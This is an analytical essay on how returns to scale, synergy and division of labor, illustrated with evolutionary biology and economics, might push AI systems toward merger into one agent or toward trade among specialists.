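# Returns to scale and division of labor as pressures toward unified AI systems

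## What merger, trade and scale mean for living things and AI systems

Living things, firms and machines often produce more together than apart. This can happen because each member produces more in a larger group, or because members who specialize outproduce members who each do everything. Biologists use these effects to explain why independent organisms have several times fused into larger ones, and economists use them to explain why firms grow and countries trade. Both effects can also arise among AI systems, where they might push separate systems to merge into one agent or to keep trading as specialists.

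The human body is a case of merger. Its distant ancestors were single cells that fed and reproduced on their own. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, traces bodies to clumps of cells that stayed attached after dividing. Some descendants of those clumps are animals whose muscle and nerve cells cannot live alone and whose reproduction depends on eggs and sperm.

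Suppose one laboratory has built the best AI system for designing drugs and another has built the best one for testing them. The laboratories could keep the systems separate and sell each other their services, which is trade, or put both systems under one set of goals and one decision process, which is merger. The systems work together either way, so knowing that they do better together isn't enough to predict which arrangement to expect.

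### Transitions, superorganisms and singletons

A major transition is an evolutionary change in which formerly independent units become parts of a new, larger individual. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, stress that the units could once replicate by themselves. Bourke's standard examples are the eukaryotic cell (the complex cell found in animals and plants), the many-celled body, and the colony of ants, bees or termites. To count as an individual, the larger unit must have parts that depend on one another, coordinate toward common reproductive goals, and have little conflict among themselves. A herd of antelope doesn't qualify, however closely it keeps together. Some biologists use "major transition" more broadly, and the list that Corning and Szathmáry (2015) give also includes the genetic code and human societies, but the narrower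 use suits a question about merger.

A superorganism is a group of organisms so integrated that it functions as one. *Human societal development* compares the ants in a colony to the cells of a body, except that ants can walk around. Biologists disagree about which groups qualify. According to Bourke, Jacobus Boomsma counts a colony as a superorganism only once its workers commit irreversibly to their role while still developing. In a looser society, a helper may still leave, mate with an outsider and return to replace the queen. Bourke accepts that irreversible commitment matters but treats the transition as a longer process, in which simple groups form, hold together and slowly grow more complex.

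The term singleton comes from the study of humanity's long-term future. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A merger does not necessarily create a singleton. If two of ten rival AI systems merged, the resulting agent would still have eight rivals. A singleton also does not require its members to merge into one agent, since it may contain many agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does.

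### Like units and unlike units

In 1997 the biologist David Queller sorted the major transitions in evolution into two kinds, fraternal and egalitarian. Fraternal transitions join similar, interchangeable units, such as the cells of a body. Egalitarian transitions join different kinds of units, such as the two partners that formed the eukaryotic cell when one engulfed the other.

Units of the same kind first benefit from joining because of their numbers. A clump of identical cells, for example, may be too big for a small predator to swallow, even though every cell in it does the same things. Specialization comes later. Units of different kinds benefit at once, because each partner has functions the other lacks. *Evolutionary Connectionism* adds that the two kinds of union require different changes to last. Units of the same kind need traits that keep relatives together, such as a life cycle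 in which each new group starts from very few founders. Partners of different kinds, which used to reproduce separately, must come to be inherited together.

The two kinds of union also limit conflict differently. Queller names kinship for fraternal transitions and mutual dependence for egalitarian ones. The cells of a body grown from one cell are genetically identical, so a cell can give up reproducing without any evolutionary loss when its sisters reproduce instead, because they pass on the same genes. Partners of different ancestry lack this kinship, and each normally goes on reproducing, but they stay together because neither can do without the other.

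The units in an AI system can be alike, such as a thousand copies of one model, or different, such as the drug designer and the drug tester. The cells of a body have a common interest because they share genes and selection works through genes. The comparison with AI is weaker here, because no such mechanism guarantees that copies of one model will pursue the same goal.

### Scale and specialization are separate things

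Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow in proportion. Let F(x) be the output from inputs x, and let F(kx) be the output when every input is multiplied by a number k greater than 1. Returns are increasing if F(kx) is more than k times F(x), constant if the two are equal, and decreasing if F(kx) is less. For example, a workshop has increasing returns if doubling its staff, floor space and machines more than doubles its output.

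A firm has economies of scale when its average cost per unit falls as output rises. This coincides with increasing returns to scale when input prices stay fixed, but prices often change. A firm that needs twice as many chips to do twice the work has constant returns, but it still has economies of scale if its supplier discounts large orders. A firm with increasing returns can lose its cost advantage if its own buying drives up input prices.

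Division of labor is an arrangement in which different units perform different tasks and depend on one another's output. Increasing returns to scale can occur without it. A storage tank with twice the length, width and height needs about four times the metal but holds eight times the liquid. Specialization can also bring gains when returns to scale are constant. A good baker and a good butcher both eat better if each sticks to one trade and they swap, but adding a second, identical pair exactly doubles the village's bread and meat.

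The ideas overlap because specialization is one common source of scale economies. Edwards and Starr, in *A Note on Indivisibilities, Specialization, and Economies of Scale*, class it as a special case of indivisibility, meaning that some inputs come only in whole units. Half of a surgeon's training is no use, for example, and the full cost is easier to bear when it is spread over many operations. Adam Smith held that the extent of the market limits the division of labor. *The Division of Labour and Increasing Returns to Scale* finds that this law does not require increasing returns. It depends on how scale affects economies of scope, the savings from carrying on several activities together. A village carpenter who makes both tables and coffins saves by using one set of tools for both. If that saving shrinks as orders grow, the trades will tend to split.

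Specialists also don't need to belong to the same body or firm. Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution*, point out that partners of different species exchange goods and services, much as members of one colony do. Evidence that specialization is beneficial therefore doesn't by itself show that merging is beneficial.

### Models, copies and agents

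A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over an enormous number of examples or attempts. Inference is running the finished model to get work from it. Both use compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts training's recent share of AI data-center capacity at nearly 70 percent and projects that the balance will shift toward inference over five to ten years. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes inference as already the dominant cost of deployed AI. The two claims describe different things, since total capacity includes machines training models that are not yet in service.

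Because the weights are only data, a laboratory can load them on many machines and give each running copy a different job. The copies begin with the same abilities, then see different material as they work. *AGIs as collectives* expects strong incentives to make many copies of any capable system, and to put the copies in contact where the work yields new knowledge. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

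An agent is a model set to pursue a task over many steps. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, reasons at length in text that the user may never see, changes the program and runs it again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to. Thousands of agents may run on a single model, and one agent may use several models.

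### Four ways for AI systems to be one

When people call several AI systems "the same AI", they may mean that the systems run on the same weights, that they have the same owner, that they pursue the same goals, or that one process decides what all of them do. Each of these can be true without the others. Merger requires both common goals and a common decision process.

Sharing the same weights does little to determine whether AI systems work together. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a hospital and a ring of fraudsters can run identical files for opposed purposes without knowing about each other. Open-weight models are a significant case, since the Singapore report estimates that they trail the frontier by only 3 to 12 months and links powerful ones to many incidents of misuse.

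Common ownership is also weak evidence that AI systems are unified. One company may own a translation model and a weather model that have different weights, serve different customers and never communicate. It may even rent out agents to both sides of a negotiation, where one works to raise the price and the other to lower it, though they may share the same weights. If the two drug laboratories merged into one company, their systems might carry on exactly as before.

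Agents can also share a goal but make decisions separately. For example, two charities might each use their own AI system to reduce deaths from malaria. Without a joint plan, both may send nets to one village and none to the next. Bostrom would count a world as a singleton, in a broad sense of "agency", if all its advanced agents held the same values. That world would still lack the single decision process that merger requires.

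For the opposite case, suppose shipping firms have agents that differ in weights, owner and aims, and bind them all to one arbiter that assigns berths in a crowded port. The agents then share one decision process for berths. If the arbiter's rulings covered everything the agents did, it would govern them completely, but their aims would still differ.

A merged system also doesn't need uniform parts. The drug designer and the drug tester could have entirely different weights and still follow one plan, much as a eukaryotic cell has one genome in its nucleus and another in its organelles.

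### The argument for merger

Writers on AI often run the steps of this argument together. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a blog post, makes the whole argument in three paragraphs. It says that many industries have large economies of scale, but companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Copies of an AGI that were all loyal to one person would avoid most of that cost. A country that put all its productive resources under one such AGI could then out-compete countries that did not. This reasoning has five premises.

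1. Units produce more together than apart.
2. The gain keeps growing with size.
3. Trade among independent units cannot capture it.
4. Internal costs do not overtake it.
5. Competition or choice is strong enough to bring merger about.

Invented numbers for the two laboratories show how the premises fit together. Suppose each system alone produces 100 units of value a year, and the two under one plan would produce 260 before the cost of running the joint operation. The first premise holds, with a gain of 60. (In biology, the synergism hypothesis treats gains of this sort as the underlying cause of cooperation.) Suppose also that the laboratories could reach 240 by trading, after paying for their contracts. Trade then captures 40 of the 60, so merger is better than trade only if its internal costs are below 20. With internal costs of 10, merger yields 250, which is more than trade. If those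 costs rise to 30, it yields 230, less than trade but still more than the 200 the laboratories would produce in isolation. In general, merger produces more than trade when M − K > T, where M is merged output before internal costs, K is those costs and T is output under trade. A comparison of merger with isolation leaves out T, so it cannot support the third premise.

The second premise is that merging remains advantageous at every size, which is necessary for one agent to absorb all the others. For example, a group of 1,000 must produce more than two groups of 500, and a group of 2,000 must produce more than two groups of 1,000. If the advantage ran out at 500, the argument would support many merged agents of about that size that could trade with one another.

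The third and fourth premises concern the choice between buying a service and organizing it in-house, which the economist Ronald Coase described for firms. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) applies his reasoning to future AI minds. Outside contractors usually need a well-defined project whose result both sides can check, while a manager can simply reassign an employee when plans change. Better communication makes both contracts and large organizations cheaper, so it can favor either choice. The essay predicts specialization at small scales and unification at large ones. On in-house coordination, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts human speech, at roughly one word a second, with AI systems that might pass internal states to one another at terabytes a second. It also expresses the hope that the parts of an AI would lack the private ambitions that trouble large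 human organizations.

A large net gain is not enough to bring about a merger. In evolution, mergers spread through natural selection, because groups that do better leave more descendants. Merged AI systems might likewise drive separate ones out of the market, or their owners or governments might choose merger for its benefits. Either route can meet resistance. Two laboratories may refuse a profitable merger because neither will give up control. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes another obstacle, in which weaker AIs that see one rival pulling ahead can form a coalition. The leader may then lose to the coalition even though it could beat any single member.

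## Synergy as the cause of cooperation in evolution

The argument for merger starts from the premise that units produce more together than apart. In a 1983 book, Peter Corning, a theorist of complex systems, used this premise to explain why some living systems have become more complex over time, from single cells to wolf packs and nation states. His synergism hypothesis is that synergy, an effect that units produce together and could not produce separately, caused this increase in complexity.

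*The "Synergism Hypothesis" Thirty Years Later* (Corning, 2011) argues that the gains from cooperation in one generation help cause cooperation in the next. For example, two hyenas that hunt together catch prey that neither could catch alone. Hyenas that eat better raise more cubs, and if the cubs inherit the tendency to hunt together, the next generation contains more joint hunters. Corning compares this to a market, where makers produce more of a new product if it sells well and drop it if it doesn't. He accepts that the hypothesis explains why cooperation exists but not how it works, just as the market explains why cars exist but not how an engine works.

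The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry independently reached a similar view in their books on the major transitions in evolution, and Szathmáry later joined Corning in restating it. Corning and Szathmáry leave open how organisms first come to cooperate. A chance variation, an accidental partnership or a new habit may bring them together, and the benefits then determine whether the arrangement lasts.

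### Kinds of synergy

Synergies of scale come from the number of participants alone. *The Synergism Hypothesis* (1998), an essay with the same title as the book, gives the example of myxobacteria, which prey on other microbes. A colony can engulf prey too large for a few cells. It also releases digestive enzymes in high concentrations, whereas a lone cell's enzymes would drift away. A threshold effect appears only once enough participants have joined, and for the hyenas two are enough.

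Partners produce synergy when they perform complementary functions. The bacterium *Anabaena* lives in chains of cells that can both photosynthesize and capture nitrogen, but the oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen. When nitrogen runs short, some cells lose their chlorophyll and specialize in capturing nitrogen, while their neighbors keep photosynthesizing. The chain gets both products, which no single cell could make at the same time.

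Organisms can also share risks and information. Dwarf herring in a school dodge barracudas together, which greatly lowers the danger to each fish. A bird that gives an alarm call can warn its whole flock, and sometimes other species too.

None of these gains is permanent. Emperor penguins cut their energy use by 20 to 50 percent by huddling through the Antarctic winter, but they have no reason to huddle in summer. Crowding can also do harm by spreading parasites and making neighbors compete for food. The benefits of a synergy have to outweigh its drawbacks in the conditions where the organisms live.

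### Synergistic selection

Maynard Smith introduced the term "synergistic selection" in 1982 for selection that favors cooperation among unrelated individuals because of what they achieve together. Corning and Szathmáry extend the term to every case in which synergy affects survival and reproduction. They illustrate the concept with a game from Maynard Smith's 1998 textbook.

Two organisms meet, and each either cooperates or defects. A cooperator loses c units of fitness to give its partner a benefit of b, and a defector gives nothing. Each organism has a baseline fitness W₀, which can stand for the number of offspring it would have without the interaction. If both cooperate, the combination gives each a bonus s as well, so each ends up with W₀ + b − c + s. With W₀ = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

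| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates, no bonus | Partner cooperates, bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector receives | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator receives | 1 | 3 | 5 |

(The copy of the paper on Corning's website has a minus sign before the bonus. That would give two cooperators 1 each instead of 5, so the paper's own numbers require a plus. *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* has a plus in its version of the game.)

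Without the bonus, an individual has more offspring by defecting, whether its partner defects (2 rather than 1) or cooperates (4 rather than 3). Defectors therefore leave more offspring however many cooperators there are, and they eventually take over. This happens even though everyone has 3 offspring in a population of cooperators and only 2 in a population of defectors. Economists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

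With the bonus, a cooperator that meets another cooperator receives 5, while a defector that meets a cooperator still receives 4. In general, cooperation is the better reply to cooperation when s is greater than c. Once nearly everyone cooperates, a rare defector does worse than the rest, so cooperation lasts without punishment or kinship. Defection is also stable once it is common, because a lone cooperator receives 1 while the defectors around it receive 2.

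The outcome then depends on how common cooperators are at the start. Suppose organisms meet at random and a fraction p of them cooperate. With the bonus, a cooperator averages 1 + 4p and a defector 2 + 2p. These are equal when p is one half. If 30 percent cooperate, cooperators average 2.2 and defectors 2.6, so cooperation dies out. If 70 percent cooperate, the averages are 3.8 and 3.4, and cooperation spreads. In general, p must exceed c/s for cooperation to spread. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but never removes it, so a few scattered cooperators need other help to get started, such as living near relatives who also cooperate.

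### Corporate goods

The game gives both cooperators the same payoff, but real partners often have to divide what they produce. Corning and Szathmáry use the term "corporate goods" for benefits that participants produce jointly and can split in different ways. Their examples are the meat from a large animal and the sales receipts of Adam Smith's pin factory. Corporate goods differ from public goods, such as the light of a lighthouse, which one ship can use without leaving less for the next.

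The model sets two conditions for a lasting arrangement. The total benefit must exceed the total cost, and each participant must come out ahead. The arrangement also needs at least one of four supports:

- The participants depend on one another so closely that cheating defeats itself.
- No participant has a better option elsewhere.
- The others can reduce or refuse a cheat's share.
- The others can punish a cheat in some other way, for example by expulsion.

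Suppose two hunters can bring down a deer worth 12 units of food if each spends 3 units of effort. Each could also hunt rabbits alone for a net gain of 2. The deer hunt yields a total profit of 6, so the first condition holds however the hunters divide the meat. An equal split gives each a net gain of 3, and both have reason to continue. If one takes 10 units and leaves 2, the other loses 1, which breaks the second condition. If the split is 8 and 4, the worse-off hunter gains 1, which is less than the 2 from rabbits, and will leave unless something else prevents it. The synergy is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from its size whether the partnership will last.

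Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used a rowing boat to illustrate how synergy supports cooperation. If each of two rowers has a pair of oars, one can slack while the other does the work. If each has a single oar, on opposite sides, the boat goes in circles as soon as one stops. Division of labor often resembles the boat with single oars, as with the partners in a eukaryotic cell.

All these supports can exist between partners that stay separate. The hunters may depend on each other for deer and still go home to different families. *The Synergism Hypothesis* (Corning, 2025) describes another such partnership, in which an East African acacia gives ants food and hollow galls to live in, and the ants attack elephants and giraffes that come to eat the tree. The partnership can end when the tree no longer benefits from it. Where there are no such browsing animals, the trees may collapse the galls and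 evict the ants to save water and nutrients.

Synergy therefore explains why units cooperate, but does not by itself explain why they fuse. The two drug laboratories could likewise protect their joint gain with a contract that delays payment until the tests are finished. Explaining a merger also requires showing that such safeguards fail or cost too much.

### Is the idea too broad?

The biologist David Sloan Wilson titled his 2004 review of one of Corning's later books "Beware of Theories of Everything". The warning is understandable, because the 1998 essay *The Synergism Hypothesis* uses "synergy" very broadly. Its examples include stainless steel, the meaning that appears when the letters P, O and T form a word, and harmful combinations, such as the success of a wolf pack as seen by its prey. If almost every combination is synergistic, it is unsurprising to find synergy wherever organisms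 cooperate.

*Reply to David Sloan Wilson* (Corning, 2007) argues that the hypothesis is specifically about the growth of complexity in nature and human societies. Corning accepts that synergy is an umbrella term but argues that natural selection is one too. Biologists group advantages as different as a thick coat and a quick escape under natural selection because both affect survival and reproduction. The reply is partly convincing, since researchers can measure particular synergies, as they did with the penguins' energy savings.

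Corning and Szathmáry define synergy broadly. They don't require joint effects to exceed the sum of separate contributions, partly because some joint effects are differences in kind that cannot be expressed in numbers. In Maynard Smith's game, however, synergy in this broad sense is not enough to make cooperation stable. Even without the bonus, two cooperators receive 3 each, which neither could get alone, yet defection takes over. Cooperation is stable only if the bonus is larger than the cost.

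Wu, Arranz and colleagues (2016), in *Evolving synergetic interactions*, use a narrower definition, in which an interaction is synergetic when the payoff from acting as a group differs from the sum of the payoffs from acting in pairs. For three cells, this means comparing the payoff when all three interact at once with the total from the three possible pairs. If the two are equal, there is no synergy. Because this definition can exclude some interactions, it is more useful for testing whether synergy causes cooperation.

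Corning's 2025 restatement instead extends the idea to the history of the Earth, including the oxygen that early bacteria released into the atmosphere. That oxygen made animal life possible, but the bacteria produced it as a waste product. It is hard to see how a benefit to much later organisms could have caused the bacteria to cooperate, so the example gives little support to the original hypothesis.

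### Cheating and the stochastic corrector

Corning and Szathmáry agree that synergy is not sufficient for complex cooperation. The parts must also coordinate, repair damage and contain cheating. In models of early life, cheating can destroy even a partnership in which neither side can survive alone.

Before cells had chromosomes, their genes may have been separate RNA molecules, each copying itself. Suppose that molecules of types A and B each carry out one step in making the chemical building blocks that both need. If either type is missing, production stops. Suppose also that A copies itself 20 percent faster than B.

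If the molecules mix freely in a pool, the partnership fails. In the equations for this case in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, each type multiplies at its own copying speed times the shared supply of building blocks. A larger supply speeds up both types equally, so A keeps its 20 percent advantage. B becomes rarer until production collapses, and then A cannot copy itself either. This happens even though A contributes to production throughout and so is not a parasite.

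Szathmáry and Demeter proposed a solution in 1987, the stochastic corrector model. It places the molecules in many small compartments, or protocells. A still increases relative to B inside each protocell, but protocells with a good mix make more building blocks, so they grow and divide sooner. Each division splits the molecules at random between two daughters, so some daughters receive a better mix than their parent had.

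Suppose a protocell has drifted to six A molecules and two B molecules, and each daughter receives four molecules at random. In four divisions out of seven, on average, both daughters get three As and one B. In the other three, one daughter gets both Bs and the other gets none. The daughter without B cannot grow, but its sister has two of each type and multiplies quickly. Random division therefore keeps producing balanced protocells, and selection among protocells favors them, even though A increases relative to B inside every protocell.

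This correction depends on few molecules passing between protocells, and on how many molecules each protocell contains. According to *A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes* (2021), it works best at intermediate numbers. With very few molecules, many daughter protocells lose an essential gene by chance. With very many, random division changes the mix of genes too little, and the genes that copy fastest take over. The paper also finds that selection among protocells can favor genes that join into a primitive chromosome. Genes on one chromosome are copied together, so none can copy faster than the others. This is a small case of fusion, favored because it stops competition among partners that already benefit from each other.

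*The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) reports a related result from simulations in which protocells carrying genes competed with empty ones. Some genes helped their protocell and others were parasites. When the genes copied themselves as fast as they could, they used up the resources that the protocells needed to divide, and the empty protocells won. When the genes copied themselves only once per division, the protocells carrying genes won, and the survivors contained only helpful genes. Random division mattered here too, because it produced some daughters without parasites.

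Laboratory work supports the basic mechanism. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* describes RNA that encodes part of the enzyme that copies it. Deletions create parasitic RNAs that no longer encode that part but still attract the enzyme. In water droplets suspended in oil, the original RNA can keep replicating despite the parasites. *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* notes, however, that such compartments slow the parasites down but long-term survival also depends on purging them.

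Some partnerships also work without walls to enclose the partners. *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* models RNA molecules on a mineral surface, where the building blocks do not spread far. A patch that loses one type of molecule runs out of building blocks, so balanced patches do better. Corning and Szathmáry explain that such loose neighborhoods are enough when a cooperator benefits from its own contribution, even if others benefit more. If helping leaves the helper worse off than not helping, relatives must stay together, or whole groups must compete and reproduce. How tightly partners have to bind themselves depends on the size of the joint gain, who makes the sacrifice to produce it, and how easily others can take it.

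### Synergy and kin selection

Many biologists would say that kinship already explains most of this cooperation. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) gives the standard formula, Hamilton's rule. Natural selection favors a cooperative act if br > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the actor and r is how closely the two are related. On this account, synergy might just mean a large b.

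Maynard Smith's game shows the separate effects of relatedness and synergy. Suppose cooperators are rare but meet one another with probability r because relatives stay close. Without the synergy bonus, they do better than the surrounding defectors if 2r > 1, so r must exceed one half, the value for full siblings. With the bonus of 2, the condition becomes 4r > 1, so the threshold for cooperation to start falls by half, to one quarter. Once more than half the population cooperates, the bonus maintains cooperation even without kinship.

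This agrees with Corning and Szathmáry's view that synergy and kin selection are compatible. They object to the emphasis on relatedness, citing the biologist Raghavendra Gadagkar, who found that most field studies in the kin-selection tradition measured relatedness and neglected benefits and costs. They also argue that some models, including the stochastic corrector, have no adequate kin-selection version. One can calculate relatedness after solving such a model, but this adds nothing new.

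Defenders of kin selection reply that their theory can accommodate synergy. The theory is based on inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* lists several ways to include synergy, one of which is to add a synergy term to Hamilton's rule. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* acknowledges that inclusive fitness is undefined when effects are strictly non-additive, but says that a statistical version of the rule still correctly predicts the direction of evolution. That version covers all natural selection, even among unrelated organisms, so what it explains is open to debate, according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*. *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* (van Veelen, 2025) replaces the single formula with a nested set of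 rules for different ways organisms affect one another.

The mathematical dispute has little effect on the biological point. Even when a formula includes a synergy term, researchers still have to find out how large the synergy is and where it comes from. However, the stochastic corrector and the game both show that cooperation can fail despite a large gain if no structure brings cooperators together. Kinship often provides that structure.

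Corning's recent statements are harsher than the joint paper. In the 2025 restatement, Corning writes that cooperation among unrelated individuals "utterly contradicts" inclusive fitness theory, repeating a phrase from 2011. This goes too far, because Hamilton's rule allows an organism to help a stranger when helping also benefits the helper. In Maynard Smith's game with the bonus, an organism among cooperators gives up 1 to cooperate and gets 2 back. It gains 1 overall, so the rule favors cooperation even when r is zero.

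## Three conditions under which specialization pays

Some synergies arise because partners do different jobs. *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), gives the best-known example. In a small pin factory, ten men shared about eighteen operations, such as drawing the wire, cutting it and sharpening the point. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith estimated that an untrained man working alone could not make 20 in a day, so each man in the factory was at least 240 times as productive.

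Smith attributed the gain from specialization to practice, to the time workers save by not changing places and tools, and to machines, which people are more likely to invent when they concentrate on one operation. He illustrated the effect of practice with nail-making. A blacksmith who had never made nails could produce 200 or 300 bad ones a day, one who made them now and then could produce 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work made over 2,300. His evidence for invention is weaker. He tells of a boy who tied a string to a steam engine's valve so that it would open by itself and he could play, but a later editor called the story largely mythical.

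The pin figures do not isolate the effect of specialization, because the man working alone also lacks training and doesn't know the machinery. The nail figures are a better guide to what practice adds. The boys made two to three times as many nails as a smith who made them occasionally, a large gain but far smaller than the 240-fold difference for pins.

Specialization is not always an advantage. A millipede has many similar body segments, and in some green algae every cell helps with feeding, movement and reproduction. Claus Rueffler, Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner built a general mathematical model to find out when specialized parts do better. The University of Vienna's *The Evolution of Division of Labour* (2012) reports that they found the conditions surprisingly restrictive. A part that becomes very good at one task may lose too much ability at the others. Specialization also makes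 an organism fragile, because an animal that loses its only part for a function loses that function.

*The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021) builds on that model and describes three routes to specialization. Specialization can arise when returns to each individual's effort accelerate, when the individuals already differ, or when two kinds of specialist each make the other more valuable, which the paper calls reciprocal specialization.

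### An example with two workers

Suppose two identical workers each divide a day between tasks A and B. A worker who spends a fraction x of the day on a task produces x^α of it, where α determines how returns change with time spent. The group needs both products, so its output is the total of A multiplied by the total of B. Generalists spend half the day on each task, while specialists each spend the whole day on a different one.

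| α | Returns to effort | Output of two generalists | Output of two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Accelerating | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | Constant | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Diminishing | 2 | 1 |

When α is 2, half a day's work yields a quarter of what a full day yields. The two generalists together make 0.5 of each product, so their output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When α is 0.5, half a day yields about 0.71 of what a full day yields, so they make about 1.41 of each product and their output is 2. The specialists make 1 of each product whatever α is, so their output is always 1.

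Returns often accelerate because a task takes a lot of effort before it yields anything. In the green algae related to *Volvox*, a cell must grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce, so a little effort spent on reproduction achieves nothing. Returns also accelerate when two tasks interfere with each other, as photosynthesis and nitrogen capture do in *Anabaena*. The practice and saved time that Smith described have a similar effect, because they make a full day at one task produce more than two half days.

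Suppose that one worker is twice as good at A as the other, and that they are equally good at B. With constant returns, they produce 1.5 as generalists and 2 if the better worker does only A and the other does only B. With diminishing returns (α = 0.5), complete specialization produces 2, while an even split produces 3. But output rises slightly, to 3.07, if the better worker spends 60 percent of the day on A and the other spends 40 percent on A. Existing differences therefore favor some specialization even when returns diminish, but not necessarily complete specialization.

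### What the fitness expansion measures

Cooper and colleagues study groups of genetically identical cells. Each cell divides its effort between its own reproduction and helping. Helping raises the chance that cells in the group survive to maturity. A cell's fitness is its chance of surviving multiplied by its fertility, and the group's fitness is the sum of its cells' fitnesses.

At first every cell helps equally, at the best level for a uniform group. Then some cells, the future helpers, change how much they help by a small amount h, while the others, the future reproducers, change by r. In the typical case h is positive and r is negative. The group's fitness changes by approximately

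k₁h + k₂r + ½k₃h² + ½k₄r² + k₅hr

where the five k's are numbers that depend on the group.

The first two terms measure the immediate effect when only the helpers or only the reproducers change. If all the cells are alike and have equivalent positions, k₁ and k₂ are both zero, because the group is already at its best uniform level. If the cells differ, one is positive and the other negative. These existing differences let the group gain as soon as the cells better placed to help do more of the helping.

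The k₃ and k₄ terms measure whether the effect grows or shrinks as one set of cells changes further while the other stays the same. If either coefficient is positive, each further step in that direction adds more than the last, so specialization can be favored through accelerating returns.

The last term measures how a change by one set of cells alters the value of a change by the other. Extra help does more for the group if it goes to cells that produce more offspring. A group can therefore gain when helpers help more and reproducers help less, even if either change alone would do harm. Reciprocal specialization works only if this joint gain outweighs any losses in the terms with k₃ and k₄.

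The formula holds only for small changes. It shows whether specialization can begin, but not how far it will go.

### Sharing only with neighbors

Most earlier models implied that identical cells would specialize only if returns accelerated. *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues, 2020) shows that cells can also specialize without accelerating returns in groups where they share only with their neighbors. Such groups were probably common among early multicellular life. Red algae from 1.2 billion years ago, for example, grew as simple chains.

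In the model, cells can share the means of survival but not reproduction. A cell that reproduces by dividing must first grow to about twice its length, and two cells cannot each do half of the growing. Suppose four cells form a ring, and each divides what it produces for survival equally among itself and its two neighbors. With constant returns, a generalist puts half its effort into survival and half into reproduction. It gives away as much as it receives, so its fitness is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the fitness of a group of four generalists is 1.

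If helpers and reproducers alternate around the ring, each reproducer receives a third of the output of each of its two neighbors, for a total of two thirds. The helpers have no offspring, and the two reproducers each have a fitness of ⅔, so the group's fitness is 4/3 (about 1.33), a third more than the generalists'. When α falls to 0.9, which means returns diminish slightly, the specialists' fitness is still 1.33, while the generalists' is only 1.15.

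The alternating ring gains from specialization because each helper keeps only a third of its output and gives the rest to reproducers. If all four cells shared equally with one another, half of each helper's output would go to itself and the other helper. Each reproducer would then receive only half of one helper's output in total, and the group's fitness would be 1, the same as for generalists. *How geometry shapes division of labor* (Staps and Tarnita, 2020) notes that some cyanobacteria have a similar pattern, with nitrogen-fixing cells spaced regularly along a chain of reproductive ones.

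When returns diminish, specialists produce less in total than generalists would, but more of what they produce reaches cells that can turn it into offspring. If returns diminish too sharply, this better distribution no longer makes up for the lost production. In the ring, complete specialists do better than generalists only when α is above about 0.79.

### Who decides which cells help?

Cooper and colleagues accept that specialization can begin without accelerating returns, but they dispute that it strictly requires sharing only with neighbors. It can also begin in a group where everyone shares with everyone, provided that helpers give away nearly everything. With constant returns, a helper in a group of ten must give away more than 90 percent of its output. The model of Yanni and colleagues excludes this case because a helper there always keeps at least as much as it gives to any one neighbor.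 But real examples exist, such as the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, in which the cells that form a stalk help the others disperse but get no such benefit themselves.

The more serious objection is that the alternating pattern requires some way of assigning roles, so that a cell becomes a helper when its neighbors become reproducers. Cooper and colleagues show that if cells choose their roles at random, specialization cannot evolve without accelerating returns, whatever the shape of the group. In the four-cell ring with constant returns, groups whose cells chose by coin toss would have an average fitness of ⅔, compared with 1 for generalists. They argue that signals for assigning roles are unlikely to exist before there are roles to assign, so neighbor-only sharing may rarely have started the evolution of specialization.

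Accelerating returns can favor specialization even when workers choose their tasks at random. Suppose each of the two workers in the example picks one task by tossing a coin. Half the time they pick the same task and the output is 0, and half the time they pick different tasks and the output is 1, so the average is 0.5. When α is 2, this is still twice what the generalists produce.

Peter Yunker, who co-authored the ring model, reviewed the reply for the journal and pointed out that perfect and random patterns are extremes. Cells already respond to their surroundings in many ways, and simple rules can produce an alternating pattern with some errors. Yunker also called the claim that specialization comes before patterning a postulate. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in response that imperfect coordination might be enough.

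In the ring with constant returns, the specialists' average fitness is about 1.09 if each cell takes the wrong role 10 percent of the time, still above the generalists' 1. At a 20 percent error rate, it falls to 0.91. With α at 0.9, even a 10 percent error rate is too high, because the generalists then reach 1.15. A roughly correct pattern of roles is therefore enough in some cases, but the margin for error shrinks quickly as returns diminish.

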